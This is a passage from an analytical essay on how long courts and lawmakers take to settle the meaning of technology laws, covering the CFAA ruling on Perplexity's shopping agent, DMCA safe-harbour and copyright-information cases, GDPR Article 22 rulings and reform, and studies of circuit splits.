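The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the CFAA. The court did not decide whether Amazon's refusal could close a gate, because it found that Perplexity had probably not gone through one. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) describes the technical facts behind that finding. Comet runs on the customer's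 own computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Van Buren had treated "access" as entering a system, and the court held that on these facts the customer enters Amazon's system, using the Assistant as a tool.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested another view, that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter, according to a news report on Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI. The court based its choice partly on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It feared that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026,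 *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. McCarthy also prefers it to the order it replaced, but stresses that it is narrow, because the court limited its holding to this Assistant, this website and the evidence before it. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that a provider that does more to help its users could cross an undefined line and become the party that "accesses" the site.

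An agent that runs on its developer's servers and enters the shop from there would be much closer to that line. The court also relied on the fact that the Assistant cannot work without a user's direction. That may be less true of future agents, since a customer who leaves an agent to do a month's shopping directs it only loosely. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizons of leading models would have grown more than fivefold in the nine months between Amazon's suit and the ruling.

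Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block the Assistant and left the August ruling in place. The case then went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use.

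The August ruling left this approach open because it expressly preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. If Amazon wins on contract grounds, as LinkedIn did, the courts may again not need to decide whether written terms can make access unauthorized under the CFAA.

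## What has taken so long to settle in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act?

The CFAA dispute was about one phrase, and one Supreme Court ruling ended most of it. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in October 1998, and appeals courts have spent more than 25 years interpreting several unclear terms in a single section of it. The Supreme Court has not interpreted any of these terms, but its March 2026 ruling on an older doctrine made the lower courts' answers much less useful.

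### The bargain of 1998

When somebody uploads a film without permission, the copyright owner can sue the uploader. But uploaders are numerous, hard to identify and rarely rich, so owners would rather sue the company that stores or carries the file. The Copyright Act does not say when a company is liable for its users' copying, so courts developed two doctrines, which the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes. Under vicarious liability, a company is liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could have stopped. Under contributory liability, as lower courts understood it until 2026, a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

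In the 1990s it was unclear how courts would apply these doctrines to a business that handled millions of files. Copyright owners feared mass copying, and internet companies feared damages, which can reach $150,000 per work. Section 512 of the DMCA offered something to both by creating safe harbours, which protect a service from liability for its users' infringement if the service meets certain conditions.

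The law firm Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the conditions depend on what the service does. A site that hosts uploads, such as YouTube, must promptly remove material when the copyright owner sends a notice. It also loses protection if it already knew the material was infringing and left it up. A company that only provides an internet connection stores nothing it could take down, so the notice system does not apply to it. Both kinds of company must "reasonably implement" a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances".

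Section 512 mixes rules and standards. It lists what a takedown notice must contain, for example, but does not define "appropriate circumstances." The longest disputes have been about the standards.

### What a website has to know

A host can lose the safe harbour if it has "actual knowledge" of infringing material, or if it is aware of facts that make the infringement "apparent", which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. The Act does not specify whether knowing only that pirated clips are common on the site counts as either kind.

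The media company Viacom sued YouTube in March 2007 over clips from its programmes, eventually about 79,000 of them. YouTube's own staff had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. In April 2012 the Second Circuit held that such general awareness is not enough for a host to lose the Act's protection, because both actual knowledge and red flag knowledge must concern particular clips. A host has actual knowledge if it really believed that a certain clip was infringing, and red flag knowledge if it knew facts about that clip that would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court added that a host may not deliberately avoid finding out. It sent the case back to the trial court, where YouTube won again in 2013, and the companies settled in March 2014 with a second appeal pending.

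Capitol Records and other music companies sued the video site Vimeo in December 2009. Vimeo's employees had watched, and sometimes promoted, videos that used well-known songs. In June 2016 the Second Circuit held that seeing a video with a recognisable song does not prove red flag knowledge, because the employee may have watched only a few seconds, may not have recognised the song, and may not have known whether the uploader had a licence.

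The case went back to the trial court and then returned to the Second Circuit, which ruled for Vimeo in January 2025, after more than 15 years of litigation. The court held that the music companies had not shown it was obvious to Vimeo's staff that the videos were neither licensed nor fair use. Fair use permits some copying without permission, for purposes such as criticism or parody, and copyright lawyers often disagree about what it covers. On this view an ordinary employee will hardly ever have red flag knowledge, so this second kind of knowledge adds little to the first.

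### Fair use and repeat infringers

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. Universal Music sent YouTube a takedown notice, and YouTube removed the video for several weeks. Lenz sued that July under a part of section 512 that penalises false notices. Anyone who sends a notice must state a good-faith belief that "the law" does not authorise the use. Universal argued that fair use merely excuses an infringement, so a sender need not consider it before sending a notice.

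The Ninth Circuit disagreed in September 2015. It held that the law authorises fair use and that a copyright owner must consider it before sending a notice. This duty is easy to meet, because the owner needs only a sincere belief that the use is not fair, even an unreasonable one. The first version of the opinion also suggested that software might be able to consider fair use. The court removed that passage in March 2016, so the opinion no longer addressed whether companies that send notices automatically and in bulk could meet the duty that way. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and the parties settled in 2018.

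The meaning of "repeat infringer" came up in a suit by the music publisher BMG against Cox, a large American internet provider. Cox argued that the term covers only people whom a court has found liable for infringement. Few subscribers face such a judgment, so on that reading a provider would almost never have to disconnect anyone. In February 2018 the Fourth Circuit gave the term its ordinary meaning, someone who infringes repeatedly. It also found that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy, since its staff had routinely reconnected customers soon after cutting them off, and so Cox lost the safe harbour. The court did not say how many notices make someone a repeat infringer, or what counts as "appropriate circumstances" for disconnecting one.

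| Unclear term | Case | Suit filed | Appeals ruling | Time since October 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual and red flag knowledge | Viacom v. YouTube | March 2007 | April 2012 | Over 13 years |
| Red flag knowledge | Capitol Records v. Vimeo | December 2009 | June 2016 and January 2025 | Nearly 18 and over 26 years |
| Considering fair use before a notice | Lenz v. Universal | July 2007 | September 2015 | Nearly 17 years |
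| Repeat infringer | BMG v. Cox | November 2014 | February 2018 | Over 19 years |

The last column makes the courts look slower than they were, since YouTube did not exist until 2005. Counting from the filing of each suit, the BMG ruling took a little over three years and the Viacom ruling took five. But each ruling came from a single circuit, so treating it as the end of the dispute overstates how much was settled.

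### Cox v. Sony

Later in 2018 Sony and more than 50 other music companies also sued Cox. They had hired firms to detect illegal file sharing and report the internet addresses involved. Over two years Cox received at least 163,148 notices and terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, or about one for every 5,100 notices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Cox also sent warnings and suspended accounts. In its defence, it argued that these steps had ended 98% of the infringement identified, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services*. Disconnecting an internet address also punishes people who may have copied nothing, because the address identifies a household or a business.

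Cox could not use the safe harbour because the BMG ruling covered its conduct in the same period. The trial was therefore about whether Cox was liable under the two older doctrines. In December 2019 a Virginia jury found it liable under both and decided that it had acted wilfully, which raises the maximum damages. The jury awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*).

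The Fourth Circuit took until February 2024 to decide the appeal. It rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and earned nothing extra when a customer pirated music. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that Cox had kept serving customers it knew would use their connections to infringe. Since the jury had set one sum for both kinds of liability, the court threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages. Cox said the new award could reach $1.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026). That is roughly the legal maximum of $150,000 for each of the 10,000 works.

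Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Court took only Cox's question, on contributory liability. It heard argument on 1 December 2025 and ruled unanimously for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, for seven of the nine justices, holds that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

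Both tests come from earlier cases about new technology. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony, then the defendant, liable for selling video recorders, because people could use them lawfully. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because it had promoted its software for piracy. According to Morgan Lewis, appeals courts then disagreed about whether these were the only grounds for contributory liability, and several kept their own tests based on knowledge. Thomas's opinion ended that disagreement 21 years after Grokster. Cox had known about the infringement but had not encouraged it, and an internet connection has many lawful uses.

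### What is left of the safe harbour

The music companies had warned the Court that this outcome would make section 512 pointless, because a provider that is not liable for serving known infringers does not need a safe harbour that requires it to disconnect them. Thomas replied that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability" and creates no liability of its own. Under section 512, failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a provider's other defences.

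Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, because being indifferent to infringement is not the same as intending to help it. But she thought the majority had no good reason to limit contributory liability to two forms, when earlier cases had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting. She also objected that the ruling "consigns" the safe harbour "to obsolescence". Congress had encouraged providers to act against piracy by protecting those that did from liability, but that protection gives little incentive to a provider that is not at risk of liability anyway. In her view, providers may now sell a connection to every known infringer and do nothing about the infringement.

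Thomas is more convincing on the text, because having a defence to a claim does not prove that the claim would otherwise succeed. Congress may also have offered the safe harbour because it did not know how far liability would reach. Sotomayor is more convincing on the practical effect, at least for internet providers. The Fourth Circuit had already ruled that charging a flat fee does not create vicarious liability, and the Supreme Court has now removed most contributory liability.

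The safe harbour is still useful to websites that host uploads, so they have reasons to comply with its conditions. They may earn advertising money from infringing videos and can delete them, which is the usual basis for vicarious liability. Goodwin points out that a platform that hosts and distributes content can also face claims for direct infringement. But the long argument over red flag knowledge matters somewhat less now, because knowing about an infringement and doing too little is no longer enough for contributory liability.

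The definition of settling time used so far doesn't account for a settled rule losing its practical importance. The Fourth Circuit took until 2018 to say who counts as a repeat infringer, and eight years later internet providers had much less reason to care, although nobody had overruled the court's definition or amended the text. The safe harbour was only as valuable as the liability it protected against, and judges had created that liability and could narrow it without touching section 512. Congress could restore the old incentive by defining contributory liability in the statute or by making the safe harbour's conditions compulsory, two of the options that the Congressional Research Service lists. Either change would give courts new wording to interpret.

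### Removing an author's name

As section 512 became less important, section 1202 became more so. The DMCA also bans breaking digital locks, with exemptions reviewed every three years. Section 1202 bans removing copyright management information, such as a work's title, its author's name and the terms for using it. Congress added section 1202 to meet a 1996 treaty, when people worried that digital copies would circulate without any sign of who owned them.

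To win, a plaintiff must show that the defendant removed the information intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide an infringement. Suits have failed on the knowledge requirement before. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against photographers whose names had disappeared when estate agents' software processed their pictures, because they had not shown that the loss made infringement any more likely.

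Section 1202 appeals to plaintiffs suing AI developers because damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and the work need not be registered with the Copyright Office, which most news sites don't do for each article. Sookman (2024), in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI*, suggests that plaintiffs who complain only about missing names, and not about copying, may also hope to keep fair use out of the case. That may not work, because in June 2025 a California judge who had found Meta's AI training to be fair use also rejected the section 1202 claim, reasoning that Meta had no infringement to hide.

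The suits use two theories. One is that a model's output reproduces someone's work without its credit. The other is that the developer removed the credit while preparing the work for training.

The first big test of the output theory began in November 2022, when anonymous programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, a site where developers share code. Copilot, an AI coding tool, was trained on public code on GitHub, much of which anyone may reuse if they keep the author's name and licence attached. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without the name or licence.

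In 2024 the trial judge dismissed this claim for good, because the programmers had not shown that Copilot was likely to produce work identical to theirs. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) explains the "identicality" requirement behind the decision, which is that the copy without the information must be identical to the original. Because not all other courts had accepted this requirement, the judge made an exception and let the programmers appeal immediately, in September 2024. The appeal still took two years. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the time horizons of leading models would have grown about 45-fold in that period.

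On 16 September, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, so they were entitled to sue. But section 1202 forbids people to "remove or alter" information, and the court held that Copilot does neither, because it writes new code that never had the information. By this reasoning, someone who types out a poem from memory and leaves off the poet's name has not removed the name from anything. The argument doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so the long wait probably did not make the answer out of date.

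In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on behalf of the EFF, which had argued that section 1202 is narrow and does not give authors a general right to credit. Groups representing authors and publishers had supported the programmers. A programmer whose code reappears without their name still loses credit, however the software produced it. The programmers can continue to pursue two breach-of-contract claims.

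The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the input theory, because the programmers had not raised it properly, but defendants are using the decision anyway. The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing copyright information from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

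In New York, the input theory met an earlier obstacle. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires a real injury of a kind that courts have traditionally recognised. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites, sued OpenAI in February 2024 for allegedly stripping titles and authors' names from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit that November because the publishers had shown no harm from the removal. That same month, in the same courthouse, Judge Jed Rakoff allowed a very similar claim by The Intercept, another news site, to proceed. Rakoff considered the injury the same kind as in ordinary copyright suits, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025).

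On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit revived the Raw Story case by two votes to one. According to Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own victory, the court focused on text extraction, in which software pulls the words of an article out of a web page and leaves the rest behind. The court found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that this step involved an unauthorised copy, which is a traditional copyright injury. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if their names had stayed on the articles. This objection is serious because it suggests that the injury comes from the copying, while section 1202 is about the removal of copyright information. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, notes that the majority left open whether removal is an injury by itself.

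The two appeals courts' rulings are compatible. Both allowed the plaintiffs to sue, but only the Ninth Circuit considered whether anyone had violated section 1202, and it did so only for outputs. Neither court has decided whether a developer breaks the law by removing names from articles to make training data. Raw Story can now file an amended complaint, almost three years after it sued.

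## How long did Europe's rule on automated decisions take to interpret?

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR on 7 December 2023, seven years and seven months after EU lawmakers adopted it. The dispute over the US computer crime law lasted more than four times as long. But an earlier version of the EU rule dates from 1995, and the court left open how much a human has to do before a decision stops being automated. Less than two years after the ruling, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22.

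### What the article covers

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A court can apply the article only if it finds that there was a decision, that it was based solely on automated processing, and that its effects were serious enough. The GDPR defines none of these terms. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives a cancelled contract and a refused social benefit as examples of legal effects. A recital, which is a numbered paragraph in the law's preamble, gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

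A company may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

The word "solely" gives companies an easy way to avoid the rule. Suppose a lender's software rejects 1,000 applications a day and one employee clicks to confirm each rejection, spending less than 30 seconds on each in an eight-hour day. If the click means the decision is no longer solely automated, Article 22 doesn't apply and the lender owes the applicants none of these safeguards.

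The idea of restricting automated decisions is older than the GDPR. A 1978 French law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which member states had to write into their own laws, extended this restriction to automated decisions in general. Courts seldom applied it, and the CJEU never ruled on it in the 22 years before the GDPR replaced it. People probably had little reason to sue, since someone who is refused a loan rarely knows how the lender decided and may try another lender instead.

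Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the old rule in January 2014, in a suit against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. It held that a credit score is not an automated decision if a person still makes the final decision based on it. Almost ten years later, in another case about SCHUFA, the CJEU took a very different view.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA supplies lenders with a score that predicts how likely somebody is to repay. It puts the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.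 It added that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018, less than five months after the GDPR began to apply. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ challenged that decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU on 1 October 2021. SCHUFA argued that the CJEU should not answer, partly because it had already erased the score in dispute. The CJEU presumes that a national court's questions are relevant, and it answered the question.

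In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU took the three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, because the recital says a decision "may include a measure" and the article covers acts that affect people significantly even without legal effects. It dealt with the second condition in one paragraph, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculates its scores automatically. On the third, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A score on which a lender "draws strongly" therefore affects the applicant significantly, and calculating it is an automated decision by the credit agency.

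The court also considered the consequences of SCHUFA's reading. The credit agency would not have to explain the score, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain its decision but couldn't, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. This is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because it shows that applicants would have rights they could not use.

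The court's treatment of "solely" is less satisfying. Once the score counts as the decision, the condition is almost always met, because software produces nearly every score. The dispute then becomes whether the score's user "draws strongly" on it, a phrase that does not appear in Article 22. The phrase came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU repeated it in its answer without saying how strong the influence must be.

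OQ did not win outright either, because automated scoring is lawful if national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Germany has a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### Counting the delay

| Starting point | Date | Time to the SCHUFA judgment |
|---|---|---|
| EU adopted the 1995 directive | 24 October 1995 | 28 years 1 month |
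| EU adopted the GDPR | 27 April 2016 | 7 years 7 months |
| Regulators first adopted guidelines | 3 October 2017 | 6 years 2 months |
| GDPR began to apply | 25 May 2018 | 5 years 6 months |
| OQ complained to the regulator | 18 October 2018 | 5 years 1 month |
| German court referred the question | 1 October 2021 | 2 years 2 months |

The regulator took nearly 20 months of the five years that followed OQ's complaint, and almost 16 more months passed before the German court sent its question to the CJEU. By then, more than half the time had passed. But the European case had neither of the two longest delays in the American computer crime dispute, which were the 15 years before the first major appeals ruling and the years in which appeals courts disagreed.

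At the doubling time of seven months that METR first reported for the period since 2019, the time horizons of leading AI models would have grown about 13-fold between the reference to the CJEU and its judgment. This growth hardly affected the answer, because statistical credit scoring was decades old when OQ complained. The 28 years counted from 1995 measure how long people lived without an authoritative reading better than they measure how slowly the court worked.

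### How the guidelines compare

National data protection authorities had published their own interpretation of the rule years earlier. Their joint body, then called the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them on the day the GDPR began to apply.

Article 22 is worded as a right, and lawyers disagreed about what that meant. If it were only a right to object, a company could let software decide everything until somebody complained. Under the guidelines, it was a prohibition, which companies must obey even if nobody objects. The CJEU confirmed this interpretation six years later, calling it "a prohibition in principle" that people do not need to invoke individually.

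The guidelines were less useful to credit agencies. Under them, a loan decision is solely automated if an algorithm makes it alone, but not if a person makes it with the help of an automatically produced profile. An agency could reasonably have inferred that Article 22 did not cover supplying scores to human loan officers. After the SCHUFA judgment, the article could cover this if those officers nearly always followed the score.

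### What explanation is a person owed?

The recital that gives examples of significant effects also mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 does not mention this right, and recitals cannot create rights, though they help courts interpret a law. However, three other articles require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

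Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They argued that lawmakers had deliberately left it out of the binding text, and that the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" meant a general account of how a system works, not the reasons for one person's result. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps the person to use their other rights, and that nobody can contest a refusal without knowing something about the reasons for it.

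The dispute lasted until 27 February 2025, when the CJEU ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit too weak. The court held that she could require the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it, but the agency might comply by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed explanations of that kind in 2017, which companies could offer whether or not the law required them.

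This is much closer to Selbst and Powles's position. The ruling came eight years and ten months after the GDPR was adopted, and six years and nine months after it began to apply. The court also held that a company cannot refuse to answer simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

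It is less clear how much a company has to explain about a more complicated model. A company that uses a scorecard adding up 20 weighted factors can say exactly which ones counted against the applicant. If it uses a large neural network instead, it can change one input at a time and report which changes flip the answer, but that may reveal little about the principles behind the answer.

### How much human involvement is enough?

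Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The CJEU has not said how much involvement is enough, and courts can disagree about the same process.

Uber drivers dismissed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. In 2021 the trial court accepted that the dismissals were not solely automated, because members of an Uber risk team had reviewed them. In April 2023 the appeals court disagreed and described the human involvement as little more than symbolic.

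The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar practices. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority announced the fine on 21 August 2026 and that its deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

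The appeal may produce a ruling on human involvement, but a case about fully automated suspensions would not necessarily show how much involvement makes a decision human. This is harder to judge when an employee does review the file. Suppose a loan officer spends ten minutes on each application and agrees with the score 97% of the time. Under the guidelines, this would probably count as a human decision, because the review is real and the officer could reject the score. But the agency that supplied the score may still have made an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment, because the result nearly always follows its score.

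The rate of agreement cannot settle the question by itself, because officers may agree with the software out of carelessness or because they checked the case and the software was right, as it usually is. As models improve, careful reviewers will have fewer reasons to overrule them, so their records will look more like those of people who never read the file. A court would then need evidence of how reviewers handle cases, such as how long they spend on each one and whether they check anything the model did not.

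It is also unclear whether the SCHUFA reasoning covers a company that calculates its own scores. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties and that information was getting lost between two of them. A bank with its own model has all the information, so that reason for treating the score as a separate decision doesn't apply. Employers face the same uncertainty when software ranks job applicants and a manager interviews only the top ten. The UK, which replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, lets ministers define meaningful human involvement by regulation.

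### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a pair of measures. One would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and related data laws. The second is meant to simplify the rules, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The proposals came less than two years after the SCHUFA judgment and less than nine months after the judgment on explanations.

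The Commission wanted Article 22 to say that companies may take automated decisions if one of three conditions is met. The original wording gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions, with the same three conditions as exceptions. The two versions are almost the same in logic, since both forbid automated decisions outside the listed cases. But EU courts generally read exceptions to a protective rule narrowly, and companies could argue that conditions for permission should be read more generously. They could also argue that the new wording removed the prohibition the CJEU had found in the original.

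The Commission's text also includes a second change with a more direct effect, under which a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. At present, a company can rely on the contract exception only if the automated decision is "necessary", and the guidelines accept this only if no less intrusive method would be effective. A bank with enough loan officers to decide applications would struggle to meet that test.

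The proposal then went to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and to the European Parliament. Both must agree before it becomes law. The first Council draft, from February 2026, appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed its removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, reorganises the article but restores the wording about a person's right. Its recital keeps the Commission's point about contracts, that a company could automate a decision even if a human could take it. It adds that if several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

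Supporters of simplification found this disappointing. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council was cutting back the changes to the law itself while expanding the recitals and leaving more interpretation to regulators. The criticism is partly fair for Article 22. A recital is a weak place for a clarification that companies are supposed to rely on, and the May draft keeps the European Data Protection Board's task of writing guidelines on these decisions. But that task isn't new, and the Board's reading of the article as a prohibition turned out to match the court's.

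A joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees appeared on 25 June. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission cannot begin negotiating the final text until Parliament has adopted its position, so Article 22 still reads as it did in 2016.

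Another part of the proposal could affect explanations without changing Article 22. People often learn of an automated decision by asking a company for their data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse such requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This might have included drivers who ask for their records to fight a dismissal. The Council's May draft instead requires the company to show an abusive intention. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal weakens workers' data protection rights, and notes that the Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment.

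### Reopening a text after two years

An amendment can settle a meaning faster than a court. The CJEU has not decided when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, so the only answer is in the guidelines. If lawmakers disagree with that answer, they can change the text without waiting for another case like OQ's, and they can weigh the interests of lenders and borrowers in a way that judges cannot. This is the best argument for reopening Article 22, and it supports a narrow change to the contract exception.

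It does not support rewording Article 22 from a right into a permission. Regulators and the CJEU already agreed that the article is a prohibition, so new wording would reopen a settled question. Companies would argue that lawmakers meant to change the rule, and regulators would argue that lawmakers had only clarified the wording. American courts had a similar dispute over what Congress meant when it reworded the computer crime law in 1986. If the next case took as long as OQ's, a person who complained as soon as the new text applied would wait about five years for an answer.

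Two years is also a short time to judge a ruling. The SCHUFA judgment left the German court to examine national law, and lenders and credit agencies had to work out their respective duties. Lawmakers who act that early know what companies fear from a ruling but have little evidence of its effects. However, the longer they wait, the more companies adapt to the court's interpretation and the more expensive a change becomes.

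Article 22's settling time, as defined here, depends on which question was the main one. If it was whether a score can be a decision, Article 22 took seven years and seven months to settle, and no version of the amendment described above would undo that. If it was how much a human must do, Article 22 is still unsettled after more than ten and a half years. Neither the Commission's text nor the Council's May draft changes the word "solely" or defines human involvement.

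## Are these three laws typical?

Lawyers know the CFAA, the DMCA and Article 22 partly because each caused so much trouble, so these laws are a poor guide to how long a legal question usually takes to settle. Nobody seems to publish settling times for technology laws in general. But researchers have measured how long disagreements between American appeals courts, known as circuit splits, last, and courts publish how long their cases take.

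### How long American courts stay divided

*Legal Uniformity in American Courts* (Beim and Rader, 2019) studied 136 circuit splits that arose between 2005 and 2013. Beim and Rader started from a law journal's summaries of new splits, then identified every circuit that had taken a side and every case involved. The Supreme Court resolved 43 of the splits, about a third, all within three years of their start. The rest stayed open and kept producing lawsuits. The Court did not become more likely to step in as a split got older.

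The Court was more likely to resolve a split when several circuits took opposing sides at about the same time and others kept joining in. It also seems to prefer politically charged questions. It resolved 58% of the splits that most sharply divided Democratic from Republican appointees, but only 17% of those that divided them least. Many disputes over technology laws don't follow party lines, so the Court may find them easier to pass over. However, *Which Splits?*, an analysis of the reasons the Court gave for taking cases between 1925 and 2022, found that the Court pays special attention to statutes that apply widely across the economy and population. According to the same article, the Court now takes fewer cases and lets splits wait longer. It once took up a split that was 28 years old.

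*Twelve Sisters* (Shauku, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Alabama, followed 151 splits in employment discrimination, labour law, police searches and securities. Almost the same share ended, but the delays were much longer.

| | Beim and Rader | Shauku |
|---|---|---|
| Splits included | Arose in 2005–2013 | Still active in 1998–2010, whenever they arose |
| Number of splits | 136 | 151 |
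| Resolved | 43, all by the Supreme Court | 46: 39 by the Supreme Court, 6 by the circuits themselves, 1 by Congress |
| Time to resolution | Within three years | A third within 18 months, half after six years or more |
| Unresolved splits | Kept producing lawsuits | 20 years old on average |

Much of the difference in timing probably comes from how the samples were built. Shauku included any split that appeals courts still mentioned between 1998 and 2010. The sample could therefore include a split that opened in 1985 and was still active in 2000, but not one that lasted from 1985 to 1987. Because longer splits were more likely to be included, the sample makes splits look longer than they usually are.

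Beim and Rader's design has the opposite weakness. A split that opened in 2013 had at most six years to end before they published, so their data could not show whether it was resolved after ten. In 2019, for example, it still looked as if the Supreme Court would never resolve the CFAA split, but the Court did so two years later in Van Buren.

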